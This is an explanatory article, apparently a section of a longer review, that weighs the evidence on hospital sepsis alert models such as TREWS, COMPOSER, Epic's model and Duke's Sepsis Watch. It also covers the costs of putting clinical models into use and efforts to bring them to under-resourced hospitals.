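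To keep a comparison group after launch, a hospital can withhold alerts for a random share of patients, or introduce them ward by ward in random order. In the invented example, if the hospital withheld the alert for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, about 20 of them would develop sepsis, matching the true risk of 20%. The hospital could also retrain the model on that group's records without the bias. But about 8 of those 20 patients would have avoided sepsis if their doctors had received the alert. The estimate would also be rough, because 20 cases in 100 patients are compatible with a true risk from about 13% to 29%. Measuring an effect on deaths takes far more patients. One trial of a sepsis alert, in which the alert ran silently on the control wards, needed 65,250 patients, according to Critical Care Reviews.

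Lenert and colleagues recommend building the intervention into the model, which could then estimate a patient's risk with and without treatment. This does not require withholding anything, but it does require a record of who was treated because of an alert. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls for health systems to track everyone affected by a prediction. The weakness of this approach is that doctors choose whom to treat. If they treat the flagged patients who look worst, the untreated patients were healthier to begin with, and treatment will seem less useful than it is. Researchers can correct for this only if the EHR contains what the doctors noticed.

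### Studies of patient deaths

Hospitals can also judge a model by whether fewer patients died, without determining which alerts were right. Three studies of sepsis alerts report lower death rates. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a study of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) by Roy Adams and others at Johns Hopkins University. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) tested COMPOSER, a deep learning model at the University of California San Diego. A May 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, covers Epic's model at a single health system.

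| Model | Patients | Comparison | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Patients with alerts at five hospitals over two years | Alert confirmed within three hours, against alert not confirmed in that time | 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (18.7% in relative terms) |
| COMPOSER | 6,217 emergency patients with sepsis | 145 days after launch, against a forecast based on the 705 days before | 9.5%, against 11.4% expected |
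| Epic | 101,138 inpatient encounters, with or without sepsis | About four months after launch, against a forecast based on the 15 months before | 1.21%, against 1.82% expected |

All the TREWS patients in this comparison had an alert, so the study shows that patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly, but not how they would have done without an alert. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is straightforward, and such patients may be more likely to survive anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but such adjustments can miss many other differences between patients. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) examined 590 patients with sepsis and found that those whose care met a national treatment standard seemed more likely to survive. The advantage disappeared after the researchers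 accounted for differences between the patients, many of which they could find only by reading the medical records in detail.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, credits TREWS with an 18% reduction in sepsis deaths across dozens of hospitals. If that figure comes from the Johns Hopkins study, Epocrates is presenting the difference in deaths between prompt and slower responses as the effect of installing the system.

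The COMPOSER study compares periods with and without the alert and reports a reduction of 1.9 percentage points in the death rate, but more than half of that reduction depends on a forecast. The death rate fell from 10.3% before launch to 9.5% afterwards, a difference of 0.8 points that could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The forecast took account of seasons, trends and how ill patients were, so it may be right, but the study had no hospital without the alert for comparison. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would immediately notify a doctor, which is some evidence of a mechanism. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis, such as unnecessary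 antibiotics.

In the Epic study, patients received antibiotics less often than expected (43.5% of encounters against 47.0%). The study also counted deaths among all inpatients, so a change in who was diagnosed with sepsis could not distort the death rate. But the drop in deaths seems too large for the alert to explain. Deaths were a third lower than expected, and sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan. If that share held at this health system, the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. Encounters also fell from about 195 a day before launch to 111 a day afterwards, so the two periods may have covered different kinds of patients. Sepsis was less common after launch, too, perhaps because the alerts prevented some cases or because the patients were healthier.

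Randomized studies would avoid most of these problems. Boussina and colleagues cite two. In one, a trial of 142 patients, a machine learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. In the other, at a single center, patients in the group with Epic's alert spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Both studies are far too small to estimate reliably how many lives such alerts save.

### The 25% figure for Sepsis Watch

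Will Knechtle of DIHI writes in its *Impact Report Volume 26*, under the heading "Indisputable impact", that Sepsis Watch "reduced mortality by 25% at Duke University Hospital". Knechtle gives no source, dates or comparison group, and does not say whether the figure covers deaths from sepsis or all deaths. Searches of PubMed, the web and news reports found no published study supporting the figure.

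Other figures for Duke differ. DIHI's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports that the ratio of observed to expected deaths has fallen 27% since 2018, while HIMSS, a health technology association that certifies hospitals' use of EHRs, reports that Duke Health's sepsis death rate fell 31%. The figures may cover different hospitals, periods and measures, so they do not necessarily conflict, but outsiders cannot check any of them.

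Duke ran a study that might have supplied the evidence. Its registration, Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 emergency patients in one group, with no controls. According to The Batch's *Prognosis*, Sendak said the trial ran from November 2018 to July 2019 and significantly improved response times, and that the team planned to publish the results soon. In January 2024, Boussina and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

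Without a published method, readers cannot tell how much of the reduction reflects changes in record-keeping. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, notes that recorded sepsis hospitalizations in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade and asks whether documentation has changed more than patients' health. If a hospital with 10 deaths among 100 sepsis patients starts to record 33 additional patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, its death rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, a 25% reduction, though the number of deaths is unchanged. Duke uses a broad definition, under which more than 20% of adults admitted through its main emergency department develop sepsis, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

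A ratio of observed to expected deaths has a similar weakness. Hospitals usually calculate expected deaths from patients' recorded conditions, so more thorough records can lower the ratio even if the number of deaths stays the same. For example, DIHI reports that recorded diagnoses of low sodium rose by 126% after Duke introduced software in January 2026 that prompts surgical teams to document conditions visible in laboratory results. The software was introduced too late to affect the 27% figure.

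In an early account, DIHI also reported that compliance at Duke's hospital with the national standard for sepsis care within three hours had doubled since launch. But doing more of the recommended steps does not necessarily save lives. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 117,510 patients at 114 American hospitals before and after the government began measuring compliance with that standard in 2015. Doctors ordered more lactate tests, but the combined rate of death in the hospital and discharge to hospice did not change.

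Duke may already have the records for a better test. According to DIHI, Sepsis Watch reached Duke Raleigh Hospital in June 2019, about seven months after its launch at Duke University Hospital. Only Duke University Hospital had the alerts during those months, so researchers could compare how death rates changed at the two hospitals, using the same definition of sepsis. There might be too few deaths for a firm answer, but the comparison would help separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over the same period.

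## What it costs to put a model into use, and who can do it

Running a model silently, setting local thresholds and arranging comparison groups all require staff time and access to live data, and a hospital has to pay for both before it knows whether the model is worth having. The 2019 commentary reports that putting one tool into use at Duke cost $220,000. It also gives a figure of $15.4 billion a year for the United States, but that is not the cost of putting a model into use.

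### The two cost figures

Duke's tool looked for patients with chronic kidney disease who were likely to need dialysis. According to Duke Health's *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care*, the disease usually causes no symptoms until its later stages, and early treatment can slow it. A health system therefore has good reason to search its records for people at risk. Duke started with 46,000 Medicare patients, and the model picked out 1,100 for a team of clinicians to review, according to Health Data Management's *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients*.

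*Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) gives the exact cost of validating the tool and integrating it into clinical work as $217,138. The 2019 commentary also includes "developing" the tool in that cost, which could suggest that Duke paid to create the model. In their 2020 review of 21 products, Sendak and colleagues identify the model as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which researchers in Canada had published in 2011. It is a regression equation, an older and simpler kind of model than deep learning, and researchers had already tested it on patients from more than 30 countries. The figure is stronger evidence for the commentary's argument than the commentary's wording suggests, because Duke spent that money to use an existing, well-tested equation at one health system.

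That price is not prohibitive for a single tool. If the sum covers the program for the 46,000 Medicare patients, it comes to about $5 per patient, or just under $200 for each patient the model picked out, far less than the cost of dialysis. Sendak, Balu and Schulman estimated that repeating the work at every multihospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million. That is about 179 times what Duke spent, but only 0.14% of the $28 billion the federal government had put into EHR adoption.

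The expense becomes serious when a hospital wants many models. At Duke's price of $217,138 each, 20 models would cost $4.3 million before any maintenance, and staff would spend much of that money preparing the same laboratory results and diagnoses again for each model. This repetition is the best argument for a shared platform, on which a hospital prepares its data once. Duke's price comes from one team's work on one project, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute supported with internal funds. Other hospitals might pay more if they lack experienced staff, or less if they buy a finished product.

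The $15.4 billion figure comes from *US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually* (Casalino, Gans and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 394 doctors' practices about the time they spent on quality measures, such as the share of women who have had a mammogram. Doctors and staff together reported spending 15.1 hours per doctor per week on these measures, at a cost of $40,069 per doctor per year. The researchers multiplied that cost by the number of general internists, family physicians, cardiologists and orthopedists in the country to get the national total.

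Sendak and colleagues describe this as the cost of "abstracting and normalizing" EHR data, but practices spent 12.5 of the 15.1 hours entering information into the record solely for the reports. Only 1.5 hours went to setting up data collection and to collecting and sending the data, which is the work most like preparing data for a model. Programmers and other technology staff accounted for $630 of the $40,069, and the survey left out the cost of the technology itself. The total is therefore almost no guide to what hospitals would spend on machine learning.

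The survey does help explain why inconsistent data are expensive. Insurers and government programs often defined the same measure differently. For diabetes care, for example, one Medicare program used a blood-sugar threshold of 8%, while most health plans used 9%. Almost half of the practices said that dealing with similar but not identical measures was a significant burden. A team that tries to run one model at several hospitals faces much the same difficulty, because each hospital may record the same fact differently.

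### How Duke fitted Sepsis Watch into emergency care

The kidney program could review its patients at scheduled meetings, but sepsis requires a response within hours. Duke clinicians proposed the sepsis project in October 2015, work began in April 2016, and Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The paper's 27 authors include nurses, doctors, statisticians and engineers, some from outside Duke.

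The team first found out where care was going wrong. Staff at Duke University Hospital often gave patients some of the recommended treatment but often did not complete the follow-up steps due three and six hours later. An earlier alert system had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes. The team therefore decided to send the alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses instead of the emergency staff. These nurses already traveled around the hospital to help patients who were getting worse.

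Sepsis Watch pulls new data from the EHR every five minutes and checks whether any patient now meets the criteria for sepsis. Its deep learning model predicts sepsis before a patient meets those criteria and updates its scores every hour. Every patient who arrives in the emergency department appears on a list that the nurse can open on a tablet or phone. A black card marks a patient who already meets the criteria, and a red card marks one whom the model scores as high risk.

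The nurse phones an emergency doctor about every patient with a black or red card. If the doctor reviews the case and confirms that the patient needs sepsis treatment, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list that tracks the steps due at three and six hours. The nurse also leaves a note in the EHR so that the admitting doctor can finish the remaining steps. Emergency staff still order all tests and drugs. Because a doctor makes the diagnosis, the team could treat Sepsis Watch as decision support rather than a diagnostic medical device. The team worked with regulatory officials to make sure the software qualified.

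This illustrates the commentary's point that a model can improve a local decision without improving clinical reasoning. A doctor who takes the nurse's call learns nothing new about what causes sepsis. Duke's clinical leaders accepted a model that was harder to interpret because it predicted better, and because sepsis has many causes but the recommended treatment is largely the same for all of them. The model's inputs include whether staff have given antibiotics or measured lactate, so its scores partly reflect how Duke's doctors behave. Such a pattern would be a poor thing to teach medical students, but it can still help a nurse at Duke decide which patient to call about first.

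The deep learning model's contribution to those decisions is harder to determine. The black cards come from fixed criteria that older software could apply, and much of the rest of the system consists of a nurse, a phone call and a checklist. Duke might have gained a good part of any benefit from these alone. To find out, researchers would have to compare the full system with a version that had the same nurses and checklist but no red cards. The published evidence does not yet establish whether the whole system has reduced deaths, or how much the model contributed to any reduction.

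The system also needed attention after launch. Duke's engineers worked with Epic on the connections that deliver the data and built tools to monitor them. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, which means it was down for about 29 hours. In one incident, the data stopped updating.

### The case for academic medical centers

The commentary proposed meeting these demands with mixed teams, shared platforms and training that would let clinicians "step forward" and build technology. Sepsis Watch suggests that clinicians can help build a tool without much technical training. Its designers met repeatedly with the rapid response nurses to work out what the software should show and do. The second version kept every patient visible, whereas the first could hide a patient for 12 hours. A hospital can involve clinicians this way more cheaply than it can teach doctors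 statistics.

The commentary's evidence for training is a count of what Duke's trainees produced. From 2015 to 2017, 50 students and research scholars worked on mixed teams. Besides the papers and products already described, the eight medical students presented 18 conference abstracts and disclosed 6 inventions. These numbers measure the students' productivity, but not whether they stayed in hospitals or whether patients benefited.

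In the 2020 review, Sendak and colleagues warn that academic teams may struggle to recruit and retain the technical staff they need to turn a complex model into a product. Sendak later wrote that industry and universities eagerly sought many of DIHI's former trainees. That is good for the field, but DIHI loses their skills. Staff also take time to replace, since a new employee needs about 18 months to become fully productive, according to Will Knechtle in DIHI's *Impact Report Volume 26*.

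The 2020 review gives better support to academic centers as places to invent tools. Of its 21 products, 16 began in academic settings. The sample favors academic projects, however, because the reviewers searched 1,672 presentations at informatics and machine learning conferences, where academics often present. Many of the 16 were then licensed to companies, which the centers relied on to spread them. The 21 products had together attracted more than $200 million in venture capital.

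DIHI's own record gives some support to the argument for platforms. Its data pipeline, Monorail, processes EHR data every five minutes and serves many tools. DIHI now takes on about ten projects a year and plans twelve months for each, whereas Sepsis Watch took 31 months from start to launch. A newer tool that sorts patients' messages for nurses costs only $8 to $10 a month to run. A platform probably explains some of this difference, but the comparison is rough. Sorting messages is simpler than predicting sepsis, the monthly figure can't include the cost of the staff who built the tool, and the silent test of DIHI's deterioration model took a year, as long as DIHI now plans for a whole project.

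Anusha Prakash of DIHI writes that the AI accounts for only about 15% of what makes a deployment succeed, and that understanding people, data and processes accounts for the rest. This is an estimate from experience, and there is no obvious way to divide success into percentages. But DIHI's project plan also gives most of its time to work other than developing and testing the tool. It sets aside four months for building the team and studying the workflow, two for preparing data, three for developing and testing the tool, and the last three for deployment and measuring the results.

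A shared platform saves engineers from rebuilding the data pipeline, but much of the work still falls to each hospital, where staff have to decide who will respond to an alert and how. Duke's deterioration model runs on data from one health system, but a different team of nurses responds to its alerts at each of three hospitals. For Duke Regional Hospital, DIHI planned to set separate alert thresholds based on the model's performance at that hospital and the number of patients its nurses could see. At Duke University Hospital, nurses asked for changes after launch, including a longer pause between repeat alerts and no alerts for patients receiving only comfort care.

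Duke's success also makes its approach harder to recommend to other hospitals. Knechtle says that the pipeline took a decade of engineering and can't be bought ready-made, and that the whole system creates "competitive barriers that cannot be quickly replicated". Knechtle was urging Duke's leaders to protect and fund DIHI, and so had a reason to stress how special it is. But if the description is even roughly right, a hospital that followed the 2019 advice today might wait many years for the full benefit. Knechtle also warns that a reorganization or a few poor hires could damage the system, so copying it would be risky for a hospital with one or two data scientists.

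### Reaching other hospitals

The hospitals and clinics with the least money are already behind in adopting AI. Ciera Thomas of DIHI writes that safety-net organizations, which mainly care for poor and underserved patients and treat more than 31 million people a year, adopt it less often than other health care providers. To help them, DIHI and its former staff are working on common data standards, shared expertise and a company that brings them finished tools.

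Common standards would reduce the cost of preparing data. In their earlier draft, Sendak and colleagues gave the example of Kaiser Permanente, which could impose a common data model because it controlled all its regions. Independent hospitals have to agree on a standard. The main candidate is now FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines a common format for items such as diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results. DIHI is building EHRx, the successor to Monorail, around FHIR.

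FHIR makes data easier to move but does not ensure that they mean the same thing at every hospital. Marshall Nichols, who co-wrote the commentary, points out that hospitals may fill in only some of the fields or use their own local codes, and that a model can perform worse when important fields are missing. FHIR also doesn't address differences in when doctors order a test. A common standard could spare hospitals much of the engineering they now pay for separately, but they would still need to test the model locally.

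The Health AI Partnership, a network of more than 35 organizations that DIHI helped build, tried sharing expertise. From September 2024 to September 2025, it helped four federally funded health centers and a community hospital adopt their first AI tools, with advice from ten other organizations, including experienced health systems, a law firm and an EHR company. The tools included software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, a model that predicts missed appointments, a sepsis model and a screening tool for diabetic eye disease. By September 2025, three of the five had piloted their tools, and the other two were preparing to do so before the end of the year.

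That is a respectable result for organizations that had never used AI, but a pilot is an early step, and some tools are much easier to introduce than others. A clinic can try note-taking software with a few willing doctors, while a sepsis alert needs someone ready to respond at any hour. The program had no comparison group, and its organizers reported the results. Participants still struggled to pay for licenses, upgrades and maintenance, and had little power to negotiate with vendors. The program was also labor-intensive, with eleven organizations helping five. Thomas estimates that thousands of safety-net organizations face similar barriers. At five a year, the program would need two centuries to reach a thousand of them, so it would have to help many at once.

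After 11 years at DIHI, Sendak co-founded Vega Health, a company spun out of Duke that launched in October 2025, and is its chief executive. Vega plans to bring tools from DIHI and other developers to community and rural hospitals. In DIHI's 2026 report, Sendak wrote that over eight months the company had raised $5 million, signed contracts with two health systems and completed one implementation. At the price Duke paid for its kidney tool, $5 million would cover about 23 installations. To reach many hospitals that can't afford their own teams, Vega will have to install tools for much less than Duke paid or charge its customers a large part of the cost.

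Vega's results are too few to show whether it can do this. Sendak now advises innovators to build and validate a tool inside a health care provider, then use a commercial partner to spread it. This goes further than the 2019 commentary, which included little about how hospitals outside academic medicine would get such tools. The new advice fits the history of the 21 products, but Sendak also has a direct financial interest in it. Companies still cannot avoid local work. Prakash reports that the Summa Health test of Sepsis Watch took months of collaboration, data preparation and work on how staff would use the tool, even though Cohere Med had already licensed it.

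For now, these efforts have a tiny reach compared with EHR companies such as Epic, whose sepsis model runs in hundreds of hospitals. According to the 2020 review, hospitals quickly adopted models sold by their EHR vendor because connecting an outside model to an EHR takes so much effort. A small hospital can get a model this way without a platform or a data science team, but it may have nobody who can tell whether the model works there.

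Shared software could help hospitals test models. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) worked with Epic and the University of Wisconsin on an open-source program, the AI Trust and Assurance Suite, that lets a hospital check a model against its own records. They tried it on Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to the hospital, which Duke and Wisconsin had both used since 2017. DIHI says the program would suit hospitals with few resources as well as rich ones, but both test sites were academic medical centers with experienced staff. A better trial would test whether staff at several community hospitals without data scientists could run the tests, interpret the results and switch off a model that failed.
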